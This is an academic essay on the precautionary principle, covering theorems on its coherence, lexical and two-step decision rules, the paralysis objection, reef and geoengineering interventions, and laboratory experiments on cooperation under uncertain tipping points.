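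Boyer-Kassem's second objection is that anyone who accepts the precautionary principle would reject the Archimedean condition. If some losses are too bad for any ordinary benefit to outweigh, no improvement in the harvest can make up for a higher chance of such a loss. Peterson conceded that the intuition behind his condition is "at odds with the precautionary principle". Boyer-Kassem concludes that people who accept the principle contradict only a condition they never accepted, and that the theorem only shows where precaution departs from cost–benefit analysis.

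This answers the charge of irrationality, but the defender then has to refuse every such trade. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, finds that position too implausible to take seriously and points out that many defenders of the principle also reject it.

The last objection is that Peterson's lenient rule misstates precaution because it compares only the most likely catastrophe under each plan. Boyer-Kassem gives the example of a leaking nuclear plant, and we add numbers to it. Suppose one repair method would kill the repair team in only one possible state of the world, which has a 10 percent probability. Another method would kill the team in any of five states, each with a 4 percent probability. The rule favours the second method, although it is twice as likely to kill the team. If we merge the five states into one with a 20 percent probability, the rule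 favours the first method.

Peterson replied that some traditional decision rules also depend on how people describe the problem, but according to Boyer-Kassem, he did not explain why one description is better than another. Stefánsson's reason is that decision theorists normally treat two states as one if every plan has the same outcome in both. That would not help with a vaccine that could cause either heart failure or kidney failure, so Stefánsson applies the rule only where each plan has one possible catastrophe. A general principle that gives bad advice even in such simple cases is still wrong.

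### Small steps and separate permits

Steel objected that the Archimedean condition requires too much precision. If a council knows only that an outcome is "good" or "catastrophic" and that the evidence for it is "strong" or "minimal", it cannot say which improvement in the harvest would exactly offset a higher risk of collapse. Stefánsson therefore assumes only that some improvement would at least offset some increase in risk. His proof also does not require dominance, but it does require transitive preferences.

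The table uses the bell-curve estimate of the threshold from the course exercise. To see how the conflict arises for the lake, suppose the town chooses the option with the lower risk when the risks differ by at least 0.1 percentage points, and the option with the higher farming income when they differ by less.

| Phosphorus load | Chance of losing the lake |
|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0.14% |
| 0.22 | 0.19% |
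| 0.23 | 0.25% |

The town prefers 0.22 to 0.21, because the extra risk is only 0.05 points and the farms earn more. It prefers 0.23 to 0.22 for the same reason. But 0.23 is 0.11 points riskier than 0.21, so the precautionary rule requires the town to prefer 0.21, which makes its preferences cyclic.

A defender could instead use a fixed limit, under which the town must prefer a plan with a risk below the limit to one with a risk above it. This avoids the circle, but Stefánsson shows that it can make separate decisions conflict with a joint one. Suppose the limit is a 1 percent chance of wiping out the lake's fish, and four farms each apply to use a new chemical. Each approval would raise that farm's chance of killing the fish from 0.1 to 0.3 percent. This is well below the limit, so the town may approve each application separately for the sake of the harvest. But even if the chemicals do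 not interact, the four approvals bring the total risk to about 1.2 percent, compared with 0.4 percent if the town refuses them all. If the town decides on all four together, the rule therefore requires it to refuse them.

Stefánsson grants that some defenders could accept this, but it means a regulator cannot safely decide on one chemical at a time. A council could give each farm a share of a total risk budget, but it would need to know how many farms will eventually apply. In *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, Stefánsson notes that many other decision rules have a similar problem when trivial harms add up. Boyer-Kassem (2019), in *Comment*, also argues that work on how groups combine their opinions limits the scope of these results.

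The results do not apply when the council cannot compare any likelihoods, but Stefánsson thinks people are almost never that ignorant. For instance, people who do not know how likely a lake is to tip may still have good reason to believe that more phosphorus makes tipping more likely.

### Stewart's theorems without a complete ranking

Peterson's theorem assumed that people could rank every plan, so Boyer-Kassem doubted that it could cover outcomes people cannot compare. Stewart proves versions of the theorem that don't require a complete ranking of either plans or likelihoods. They assume only that the council can say which plans on any list are acceptable. The council may accept two plans without considering them equally good.

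The first theorem still combines the two-part precautionary rule with covariance. In the quota example, the precautionary rule makes both quotas acceptable, while covariance makes only the first acceptable. Leaving some plans unranked does not remove the conflict, but a defender can reject the second part of the rule.

The premises of the second theorem are:

1. If two plans each have one possible catastrophe, neither catastrophe is the better choice and neither is negligibly unlikely, then a plan that is sufficiently more likely to cause its catastrophe is unacceptable.
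2. There is at least one pair of plans with the same possible outcomes, only one of them catastrophic and none negligibly unlikely, in which the plan that is sufficiently more likely to cause the catastrophe is acceptable.

The second premise permits a choice that the first forbids, so the proof takes only a few lines. A defender of precaution can deny the second premise, so the proof does not show that precaution is irrational. But denying it means rejecting every such trade, even a quota that would lift a whole region out of poverty while raising the chance of a fishery collapse from 1 to 2 percent. The theorem's main contribution is to show that the conflict remains even if people cannot rank every plan or offset a risk exactly. Stewart describes the conflict as one between precaution and weighing trade-offs.

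A defender can make the precautionary rule more plausible by requiring a larger difference in risk. If only a rise from 1 to 30 percent counts, the rule will rarely forbid a worthwhile trade, but it also won't guide most of the town's decisions.

It may be better to deny that the precautionary principle implies the first premise. The Rio wording covers only cost-effective measures, and Gardiner's version applies only when people have little to gain from taking the risk. Neither seems to imply Peterson's rule, which places no limit on what the council must give up for safety. Steel's version does imply it, as Steel acknowledges. Gardiner's may too on Aldred's reading. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, Aldred takes having little to gain to mean that some outcomes are too bad for any gain to outweigh.

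### Ranking catastrophe above every ordinary good

Bartha and DesRoches (2021) and Steel and Bartha (2023) avoid the contradiction by rejecting the Archimedean condition. They use a lexical rule, which works like the alphabetical order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. As Stefánsson explains, the town scores each plan in two ways:

EU₁ = −(probability of a catastrophe)

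EU₂ = expected utility from ordinary costs and benefits

The rule chooses the plan with the highest EU₁ and uses EU₂ only to break ties. It is transitive and satisfies the other standard axioms of expected utility except continuity, which requires that a large enough chance of a benefit can justify some chance of any loss. If several equally bad catastrophes could occur together, Steel and Bartha's version minimises their expected number, so it can still choose a plan when every plan risks catastrophe.

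The drawback is that even the smallest difference in risk overrides everything else. With the bell-curve estimate of the lake's threshold, any phosphorus adds slightly to the chance of a collapse. The rule therefore sets the load at zero, whatever that costs the farms, while maximizing expected utility gave a load of 0.24 with a risk of about 0.4 percent.

The exact line the town draws between a bad outcome and a catastrophe also matters. In Stefánsson's example, a government is about to decide against a lockdown during an epidemic. Its advisers agree that without one, the number of patients in intensive care would stay at least one below the number the government considers catastrophic. Then the least trustworthy expert predicts one more patient, which reaches that number. If there is any chance that this expert is right, no economic gain can justify staying open.

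Stefánsson grants that an ecosystem collapse may be different, because a lake either crosses its tipping point or does not. But fisheries managers often define danger by a number. If a stock below 70,000 tonnes counts as a catastrophe, then under the lexical rule, losing one tonne at that threshold matters more than any amount of income. According to Stefánsson, making the threshold vague can lead to circular choices or to situations where no choice is permissible.

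The town could soften the rule by ignoring differences in risk below 0.1 percentage points, but this brings back the circular preference among the loads of 0.21, 0.22 and 0.23. If the town would pay a small fee for each change it prefers, someone could lead it from 0.21 to 0.22 to 0.23 and back to 0.21, collecting three fees. A developer could also ask for a series of increases, each raising the risk by less than 0.1 percentage points, until the lake was almost certain to collapse.

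Comparing every load with the safest one on the list would stop this. The town would choose the most profitable load whose risk is less than 0.1 percentage points above the minimum, and that load is 0.22. But if someone added a load of 0.18, with a risk of about 0.06 percent, 0.22 would no longer qualify and the town would choose 0.21. As with minimax regret, adding a plan that nobody wants can change the result.

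Bartha and DesRoches defend their rule mainly as an accurate description of how people reason about precaution in actual cases. They also defend it on practical grounds, arguing that when probabilities and values are too vague for an expected utility calculation, a simple priority on avoiding catastrophe may give better results than false precision. Stefánsson accepts that this may be true even in some very important decisions. The practical defence is less convincing when the town is comparing loads of 0.21 and 0.22 than when the safest plan costs little and is clearly safer than the others.

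### Levi's two-step rule

Stewart suggests weighing risks against benefits first and using precaution only afterwards, following Isaac Levi's two-step rule. The town starts with a set of probability distributions it considers admissible. It keeps every plan that has the highest expected utility under at least one of them, then uses maxmin expected utility to choose among the remaining plans.

In the town's earlier choice, a load of 0.20 was worth 0.20 a year and a load of 0.35 was worth 0.35 − 10p, where p was the chance of the lower threshold. Suppose every value of p from 1 to 5 percent is admissible. The higher load is best at 1 percent and the lower load at 5 percent, so the first step eliminates neither. The lower load guarantees 0.20, while the higher one could be worth as little as −0.15, so the town chooses the lower load.

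If p is between 0.1 and 1 percent instead, the higher load is best at every value in that range, and the town chooses it despite the added risk. The lexical rule would still require the lower load. With a single admissible probability, Levi's rule is the same as maximising expected utility. It therefore allows the trade in Stewart's second premise and does not always satisfy the precautionary rule in the first. Precaution affects the choice only when uncertainty about the probabilities leaves more than one plan that could be best.

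The first step can discard a plan that is reasonably good under every admissible probability but never the best. Suppose the chance of a low threshold is anywhere from 10 to 50 percent, and these made-up payoffs compare three plans with leaving things as they are:

| Plan | Low threshold | High threshold | Lowest expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow more farming | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| Build a treatment plant | 11 | 1 | 2 |
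| Plant a wetland buffer | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

More farming is best if the chance of a low threshold is below 30 percent, and the treatment plant is best if it is above. At exactly 30 percent, both are worth 4, so the buffer is never the best plan. Levi's rule therefore excludes the buffer and selects the treatment plant, although the buffer guarantees more than the plant does.

If the council removes the farming plan from the list, the buffer becomes the best plan when a low threshold is unlikely, so it passes the first step and wins the second. The treatment plant then loses only because the council removed a plan it was not going to choose. This violates one of the standard consistency conditions Stewart describes, which requires an acceptable plan to remain acceptable when others are removed.

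People who put precaution first may prefer the lexical rule, under which avoiding catastrophe comes before anything else. Others may want a large gain in either safety or expected utility to outweigh a small loss in the other. Stewart knows of no precise and coherent version of that view. Smooth ambiguity aversion comes fairly close, but it requires a weight for each probability distribution, and the town may have no good basis for choosing those weights.

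## Choosing among interventions when each carries its own risk

Most ways of protecting an ecosystem carry risks of their own. For example, a chemical that binds a lake's phosphorus might poison its fish. Critics say this makes the precautionary principle useless for choosing among interventions. Defenders have several replies, which work better for some cases than for others. Two of the hardest current cases are coral reefs in overheated water and proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight.

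### The paralysis objection

The objection is to the strong form of the principle, which requires costly regulation even when the evidence of danger is speculative. Sunstein (2002), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that such a rule "leads in no directions at all", because regulation creates risks too. Strict testing of new medicines keeps dangerous drugs off the market but also delays good ones, and a country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal.

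Regulation may also harm health by costing people money, since poorer people tend to be less healthy. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002) gives the example of a plan to cut the US limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion. The plan would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives a year or more than 100. By some disputed estimates, every $7 million to $50 million of regulatory spending leads to one death, so the plan might cause between 4 and 29 deaths a year. Higher water bills could also lead people to use contaminated private wells. A regulator who had to avoid every plausible risk of death could neither adopt nor reject the plan.

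Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to provide clear guidance only because people look at part of the problem. They mind losses more than missed gains, assume nature is benign, and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind.

The philosopher Neil Manson raised a related objection to what he called the catastrophe principle, under which the mere possibility of a catastrophe requires precaution. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, explain that the principle fails in the same way as Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell is possible. God might, for all anyone knows, punish people who believe for that reason. Similarly, any precaution could conceivably lead to a catastrophe. For example, a limit on fertiliser might bankrupt a farmer whose daughter would otherwise have grown up to prevent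 a war.

### What the replies settle

Manson's objection has the simplest answer, which is to ignore catastrophes for which there is no evidence. Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002), in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, found no authoritative version of the principle that demands action without evidence of a hazard. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, adds that a more serious threat can justify acting on weaker evidence, but only if the threat meets a minimum standard of plausibility. On this view, nobody has to act on the supposed health effects of 5G phone networks, however terrible they would be, and the council can disregard the scenario about the farmer's daughter.

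The council still has to decide how much evidence is enough. Turner and Hartzell point out that if it demands too much, the principle will no longer apply to uncertain threats, which it exists to address. There may also be good evidence of harm on both sides, for example if trials show that the lake chemical kills some fish.

A second reply is to ignore negligible risks. Sandin and colleagues imagine a food colouring that gives each person who eats it a 1 in 10¹⁹ lifetime chance of cancer. Even if everyone on Earth ate it, the chance of even one case would be less than one in a billion. A regulator can dismiss a risk without knowing its exact size if it is clearly below the cut-off. But small risks can add up, as they did for the four farms that wanted to use a new chemical. Ignoring negligible risks also doesn't help with arsenic, where the risks on both sides may be substantial.

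Sandin and colleagues blame much of the apparent paralysis on framing the decision too narrowly. Banning pesticides in a poor country might protect wildlife but cause a famine. A regulator who considered only wildlife would miss the famine as easily when maximising expected utility as when applying the precautionary principle. They propose counting the side effects and applying the principle to the precaution itself, much as Steel's consistency condition requires. Sunstein also wants regulators to take a wider view, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. A wider view helps when someone has overlooked a risk, such as that of burning coal in place of nuclear power, but a regulator who has seen both risks still has to compare them.

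Comparing the risks of acting and not acting may be easy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the precautionary principle object that Sunstein treats these risks as roughly equal, when past cases suggest that one is usually much larger. If the two are close, the regulator needs a single standard for judging every option, including doing nothing. *Uncertainty* (Farber, 2012) proposes a rule similar to Hurwicz's, which weighs each option's worst plausible result against its best. The regulator has to ask what those results are and how pessimistic to be, and politicians and the public can understand both questions.

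The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson devised a case that shows how much the decision depends on the standard. A lake is dying, and scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save it. The iron would harm land animals that drink the water. That harm counts as a loss of 5, and the death of the lake as a loss of 12.

| | Only iron can save the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway | Largest regret |
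|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | 7 |

Maximin favours doing nothing, because the worst outcome with iron is a dead lake and sick animals, while the worst without it is only a dead lake. Farber's rule gives the same answer at any level of pessimism, since doing nothing has both a better best case and a better worst case. Minimax regret favours iron, and so does expected utility if the chance that only iron can save the lake is above about 42 percent. Hansson considers doing nothing the precautionary choice. The economists Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to missed benefits. Each rule favours an option, so the town is no longer paralysed, but it can't tell from the word "precaution" which rule to use.

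### Protecting a reef from heat

Corals get much of their food from algae that live in their tissue. In hot water they lose the algae and turn white (bleaching), and they may die if the heat lasts. According to the Global Tipping Points Report 2025, warm-water reefs are already crossing their heat threshold. *More Coral Reefs May Survive Climate Change Than Scientists Once Thought* (Tomassoni, 2026) describes more hopeful evidence from a new global analysis, which maps the reefs most likely to withstand warmer water.

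In 2026, living coral on the Great Barrier Reef rose from 30 to 35.1 percent of the surveyed area in the north and from 28.6 to 31.6 percent in the centre, and hardly changed in the south, according to Xinhua's *Late monsoon gives Great Barrier Reef reprieve from coral bleaching* (2026). A late monsoon had brought clouds that cooled the water. The reef had six mass bleachings between 2016 and 2025, so one summer of favourable weather is little evidence that it is far from its threshold.

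**Cutting emissions and local pressures.** The Global Tipping Points report argues that preventing the permanent loss of coral reefs will require bringing global warming back below 1.5°C, towards 1°C. Current national commitments would probably lead to more than 2°C before 2100. Emission cuts are therefore essential, but they are slow. In the meantime, reducing overfishing and nutrient pollution can make reefs more resilient. It also gives local people cleaner water and more fish, which are worth having even if the heat threshold is well above current temperatures.

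**Breeding and moving corals.** Planting ordinary corals has not been enough in Florida, where much of the restored coral died in a recent marine heatwave (Michigan Public, 2025). Earlier projects mainly planted fragments of adult corals, according to NOAA Fisheries, the US fisheries agency. Many of these fragments were genetically identical, which can leave a reef more vulnerable to mass bleaching.

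Researchers have since crossed Florida's elkhorn corals with those from an unusually warm bay in Honduras. In July 2025 they planted 35 of the young crossbreeds off Miami beside 35 Florida corals that had spawned on the same night (Keys Weekly's *Ground-Breaking Honduras/Florida Keys Hybrid Elkhorns Planted in World-First Experiment off Key Biscayne*). In 2026 many of the crossbreeds still seemed to be doing well, and the team planned to plant at least 300 more elkhorns that year (Inside Climate News' *Scientists Outplant Experimental 'Flonduran' Corals in Florida's Dry Tortugas National Park*). Divers will check the corals planted in the Dry Tortugas every six months (University of Miami's *Scientists deploy experimental elkhorn corals to Dry Tortugas* (2026)).

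The first trial was too small to prove much. Suppose 80 percent of the crossbreeds and 60 percent of the Florida corals survived. With 35 corals of each kind, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in 15 even if the two kinds were equally hardy. With 150 of each, it would appear less than one time in 1,000. Neither trial can show any time soon whether crossbreeding weakens later generations of local corals.

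Other teams are moving corals or adding more of them. In August 2026, scientists moved 1,000 corals north to escape ocean heat (WPLG's *Coral scientists move 1,000 corals north to escape ocean heat* (2026)). In Australia, researchers raise young corals on land and place them on reefs in small devices. In an early trial, more than 85 percent were alive at about one year old, though on fairly healthy reefs (the Australian Institute of Marine Science's *Researchers a step closer to large-scale reef restoration* (2022)). The institute reports that the first season of a larger programme ran into bad weather, early spawning and delays with its automated equipment. The programme now aims to place up to 120,000 devices in the 2026–27 season (Xinhua's *Researchers launch major coral restoration trial on Australia's Great Barrier Reef* (2026)). That would average at most 40 devices for each of the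 Great Barrier Reef's roughly 3,000 reefs.

The Centre for Climate Repair's *Marine Cloud Brightening* describes how ships or other platforms could spray tiny droplets of seawater into the air. When the droplets evaporate, the remaining salt crystals help clouds form more and smaller droplets, which reflect more sunlight. Some evidence suggests that the resulting shade would help corals. In a trial described in *Casting a shadow* (Baker, 2026), shades over two species of wild Caribbean coral stopped them from losing more colour during the hot summer of 2024. These corals were only moderately bleached to begin with, probably because they already hosted heat-tolerant algae. The cooling effect of the 2026 monsoon also suggests that shade would help. But the trial used fixed shades and the monsoon clouds were natural, so neither shows that spraying seawater can cool a whole reef.

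| Option | What it could trigger | Evidence so far | Can people undo it? | What a small trial can show | If the heat threshold is near | If it is far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut emissions | Economic costs, and brief extra warming as sunlight-reflecting pollution clears | Strong that less warming means less bleaching | Largely | Little, because the effect is global | Essential but slow | Helps keep the reef below it |
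| Cut overfishing and nutrients | Lost income for fishers and farmers | Good for recovery, weaker for extreme heat | Yes | A lot, one reef at a time | Helps, but may not be enough | Works well and has other benefits |
| Breed or move heat-tolerant corals | New diseases or weaker local corals | Early survival in small trials | Hardly, once the corals breed | Survival in heat, but not slow genetic effects | May save some corals | Small gain for some added risk |
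| Brighten clouds | Changes in nearby rainfall | Shade helps, but large-scale cooling is unproven | Yes, soon after spraying stops | Whether spraying cools the water | Could help during heatwaves | Rarely needed |
| No intervention | More mass bleaching | Repeated bleaching since 2016 | Not if the corals die out | Nothing | Most of the reef is probably lost | The reef may last for some time |

Precaution, option value and robustness all favour cutting local pressures, because doing so causes little harm, keeps choices open and helps wherever the threshold is. They also favour a small trial of cloud brightening, because researchers can stop it. The three criteria can lead to different decisions about heat-tolerant corals, which people can't easily remove once they spread. This might happen, for example, in a hypothetical case where the corals have a 20 percent chance of doing lasting harm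 and a trial would show in five years whether they do.

| Plan | Corals safe, threshold near | Corals safe, threshold far | Corals harmful | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant widely now | 10 | 10 | −20 | 20 |
| Run a trial, then decide | 3 | 9 | 0 | 7 |
| Never plant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A manager who wants to avoid the worst outcome would reject planting now and choose the trial, which is never worse than not planting and sometimes better. Minimax regret also selects the trial. Planting now is worth 4 on average, and the trial is worth 7.2 if the threshold is far away but only 2.4 if it is near, because much of the reef dies during the wait. Expected utility therefore favours the trial unless the chance that the threshold is near exceeds two thirds. Quasi-option value favours waiting only while some of the reef can still be saved.

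Whether a plan counts as robust again depends on the minimum yield required. The trial never yields less than zero, but if the minimum is 5, planting now meets it whenever the corals are safe, while the trial meets it only if the corals are safe and the threshold is far off. Nothing in the comparison favours ruling out the corals permanently, unless the trial itself could let a disease escape.

### Cooling the whole planet

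Solar geoengineering means reflecting sunlight to offset global warming. In the most widely studied proposal, aircraft would release sulphur high in the atmosphere, where it would form a thin reflective haze. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo produced a similar haze and cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or two.

Supporters and opponents of geoengineering research both appeal to precaution. Supporters point out that nobody knows how close the climate is to dangerous thresholds, and that the 1992 climate treaty calls for precautionary measures to limit the harmful effects of climate change as well as its causes. The legal scholars Jesse Reynolds and Floor Fleurke made this argument in 2013. Opponents can cite a 2010 decision in which the parties to the biodiversity treaty, invoking the precautionary approach, asked governments not to allow geoengineering that may affect biodiversity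 until there is an adequate scientific basis for it. The decision makes an exception for small studies.

Hopster's account explains why the principle's wording cannot settle which intervention to choose. If there are good grounds to fear that geoengineering could be catastrophic, even limited further evidence is enough to hold it back. But one can also describe continued carbon emissions as a reckless experiment that people ought to stop. Whether the principle seems to forbid an action or require one depends on how one frames the problem. Stopping that experiment would mean cutting emissions, however, so the argument doesn't directly justify geoengineering.

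The haze would last only a year or two, so people would have to keep renewing it. If they stopped suddenly while greenhouse gases remained high, the hidden warming would return quickly, a danger called termination shock. If the haze had been hiding 1°C of warming and most of that returned within a decade, the planet would warm about four times as fast as it has recently. Many species could not move or adapt in time. In 2018 Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued that this was easier to avoid than people assumed, because there would be some months to restart the programme and any of several countries could keep backup equipment. Their argument is reasonable for a technical failure or an attack on one site, but less reassuring if a world war ends the programme or countries stop because the haze itself is doing harm. Hiding less warming, or phasing the haze out slowly, would reduce the danger.

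Researchers can learn from small trials how the particles form and spread, but not much about changes in rainfall. Alan Robock and colleagues argued in 2010 that detecting those effects against normal weather would take years of nearly full deployment. The town had the same difficulty with the lake, since it could locate the threshold precisely only by letting the phosphorus rise close to it.

Official advisers have been cautious about using geoengineering and more divided about researching it. In 2021 the US National Academies recommended a five-year research programme of $100 million to $200 million, with outdoor experiments only under strict conditions. In 2023 an expert panel for the UN Environment Programme advised against large-scale use for now. The European Commission's chief scientific advisers went further in December 2024 and recommended an EU-wide moratorium on use, with a review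 of the evidence every five to ten years. In May 2025 the UK's research agency ARIA announced about £57 million for 21 projects, including a few small outdoor experiments. Florida banned geoengineering the same year.

Option value is a reason to research geoengineering, because governments can't make an informed choice later about a technology that nobody has studied. But research may do harm if it leads governments to expect that geoengineering will limit warming and so cut emissions less. Robustness is a reason not to rely on geoengineering, since that policy fails in any future where international cooperation breaks down, but refusing ever to consider it could fail if warming proves much worse than expected. The advice to study it without using it is a reasonable compromise as long as emission cuts continue.

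### Does harm done count for more than harm allowed?

Some people would oppose geoengineering even if it did more good than harm overall, because those who deployed it would be causing the harm. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Stephen John argues that a government's duty not to harm its population outweighs its duty to do good. Suppose brightening clouds would save a reef on which 1,000 families depend, but would shift the rain and ruin 100 farming families. If causing harm counts more than ten times as much as allowing it, the government should leave the clouds alone. The farmers could also complain that someone had taken away their rain to benefit others, while the fishing families would have no such complaint if the reef were lost.

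However, it is often unclear which harms a government is merely allowing. A country that has burned coal for a century has helped to heat the water, so if it lets the reef die, it is also letting its own earlier actions do further damage. The philosopher Simon Caney objects to continued emissions partly because the people who gain from them are mostly not those who bear the risk. In 2005, Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued more broadly that the distinction between causing harm and allowing it means little for governments, which are always choosing between policies.

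Giving too much weight to causing harm, as opposed to preventing it, can also bring the paralysis back. William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen pointed out in 2021 that even a drive to the shops changes the timing of other people's lives, and so will probably cause some deaths in the long run and prevent others. If deaths caused count for much more than deaths prevented, the safest course is to do almost nothing. The distinction can still be defended if it is limited to harms that people can foresee, or to those that fall on identifiable victims who have not agreed to the risk. The government could also pay the farmers for their losses, which would answer much of their complaint. But an absolute ban on doing harm would rule out nearly every intervention on the reef, including fishing limits that deprive some families of their living.

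### False alarms and ignored warnings

The strongest historical argument for precaution is that people have often ignored warnings that turned out to be right. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published 14 case studies of such warnings. A British factory inspector warned about asbestos dust in 1898, for example, but Britain didn't ban the last common uses until 1999. The agency's report estimated that asbestos would cause 250,000 to 400,000 further deaths in western Europe over the following 35 years.

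Critics reply that regulators also act against dangers that do not exist. In a chapter for the agency's second report in 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner checked 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. They judged that regulators had acted needlessly in only four. In many of the others, the risk was real, scientists were still unsure, or regulators had never acted on the alarm.

The list of 88 cases includes only those that critics had complained about. It leaves out successful regulations and needless ones that nobody noticed, so four out of 88 is not the error rate of precaution. Hansen and Tickner also favour precaution, and someone else might have classified the unsettled cases differently. The agency's case studies have the opposite bias, because the agency was looking for warnings that had proved right. Nobody has a random sample of warnings with a record of what followed,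 so these studies show that both mistakes happen, but not how often.

In one of the four false alarms, the precaution itself did harm. In 1976 the US government feared a deadly influenza epidemic and vaccinated about 45 million people. The epidemic never came, but the vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan shut down its nuclear plants and electricity prices rose. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that the higher prices led people to heat their homes less, and that this caused more deaths than the accident itself.

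Even a reliable count of false alarms would not be enough to decide when to act, because taking a needless precaution and failing to take a necessary one may cause very different amounts of harm. If a precaution imposes a loss of 1 and would prevent a loss of 20, it is worth taking on average when the chance of the danger is above 5 percent, so the policy could be worthwhile even if most such precautions proved needless. If the precaution also does harm that raises the loss it imposes to 5, the danger has to be at least 25 percent likely.

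## How groups act when a shared threshold is uncertain

A council that has decided how cautious to be may still control only part of the problem. Several towns may drain into one lake, several countries may fish one stock of cod, and all governments share the climate. Each party bears all the losses from its own restraint but shares the benefit with everyone else. Knowing where the threshold lies can remove the temptation to leave restraint to others, but uncertainty about it often brings that temptation back, though how strongly varies between experiments.

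### A lake with ten farms

Suppose ten farms share a lake that will turn cloudy unless they cut their phosphorus by a total of 150 kilograms a year. Each farm can cut up to 20 kilograms, at a cost of 1 per kilogram, and each loses 30 if the lake turns cloudy. If the other nine farms cut 15 kilograms each, the tenth can save the lake by spending 15, which is less than the 30 it would otherwise lose, so it does its share. Every farm is in this position, so nobody has to enforce an agreement to cut 15 kilograms each.

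The farms can also get stuck cutting nothing. If the other nine cut nothing, the tenth cannot save the lake alone, so it cuts nothing either. Game theorists call this a coordination game. The farms need to trust one another, but once they expect everyone to cut, none gains by backing out.

Now suppose the required cut is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 kilograms. The lake is safe only if every farm cuts the full 20. If nine farms do so, they cut 180 in total, and each kilogram the tenth farm cuts lowers the chance of losing the lake by 1 percentage point, which is worth 0.30 to that farm but costs it 1. By cutting nothing, the farm saves 20 and accepts a 20 percent chance of losing 30, an expected loss of 6. Every farm has this incentive, so the agreement fails, the lake is lost, and each farm loses 30.

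A single owner of all ten farms would count the loss to each one. A kilogram would then be worth 3, and the owner would make the full cut. The farms are in a prisoners' dilemma, because each does better by cutting less, although all would do better if every farm made the full cut.

If the range is W kilograms wide, cutting an extra kilogram is worth 30/W to the farm that cuts it, which exceeds the cost only if W is less than 30. Uncertainty about the damage has no such effect. If a cloudy lake might cost each farm anything from 10 to 50, with an average of 30, a farm that decides by the average acts as it would if the damage were known to be 30.

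Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* develops this theory for negotiations between countries. If avoiding a known threshold is worth far more than it costs, a treaty only has to help countries coordinate, because the threat of catastrophe gives them enough reason to comply.

### Poker chips in Magdeburg

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the theory on 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but everyone lost €15 if the group bought too few. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

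Half the groups knew that they needed 150 chips. The rest knew only that the number would be between 100 and 200, and a computerised spinning wheel determined it afterwards. Half the groups in each set faced an uncertain loss of between €10 and €20, but this made no significant difference.

Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided the loss. In each of the two that failed, one student had bought far fewer chips than promised. Of the 20 groups that did not know the threshold, 16 bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss. The other four had at most a 20 percent chance, and all four suffered the loss when the wheel was spun. Students who did not know the threshold proposed higher targets than those who did, about 167 chips on average compared with 150, but their groups bought only about 79 chips, compared with 153.

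Even when the group's total was within the uncertain range, a €1 chip was worth only €0.20 to the student who bought it. But if everyone had bought all their chips, each student would have been €14 better off than if nobody had bought any.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then tested narrower ranges. An expensive chip cost its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return, so the theory predicts that groups can cooperate only if the range is no wider than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. The table combines the new results with two from the earlier experiment.

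| Chips needed | Average number bought | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 151 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 154 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 117 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 113 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 77 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

When the threshold could be anywhere from 145 to 155 chips, the other six groups still had a 30 to 80 percent chance of avoiding the loss. Cooperation broke down when the range widened to 140 to 160, and even the best group bought only 139 chips.

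Those numbers apply only to this game. If the loss had been €150 instead of €15, the formula would have allowed a range of 158 chips, so groups could in theory have coped with a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200. Users of a real lake can therefore tolerate more uncertainty if a collapse would do great harm or if restraint requires little sacrifice.

### Later laboratory results

In *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) ran a similar game in Vienna and found that uncertainty had no significant effect when only the group's total mattered. Their expensive chips cost €0.50, which raises the critical width to about 33 chips. That could explain why a range of 140 to 160 did no significant harm. Under the theory, cooperation should still fail with a range of 100 to 200, but that range had no significant effect either. The Vienna students mostly kept their pledges. They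 had no practice rounds, whereas the Magdeburg students had played five and could have learned to distrust each other during those rounds. Carlsson and colleagues do not claim to have found the reason for the different results.

In another version of their game, every member had to reach the threshold separately, so nobody could make up for a player who gave too little. Groups nearly always succeeded when they knew the threshold and nearly always failed when they did not. Some ecological problems also require everyone to do enough. For example, one untreated pond could restock a whole river with an invasive crayfish.

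Deep uncertainty may make cooperation even harder. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues found that groups did worst when they knew neither the threshold nor its probabilities. Groups coped better if their members shared the burden equally and showed early on that they would contribute. But according to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, some other experiments found no significant difference between known and unknown probabilities.

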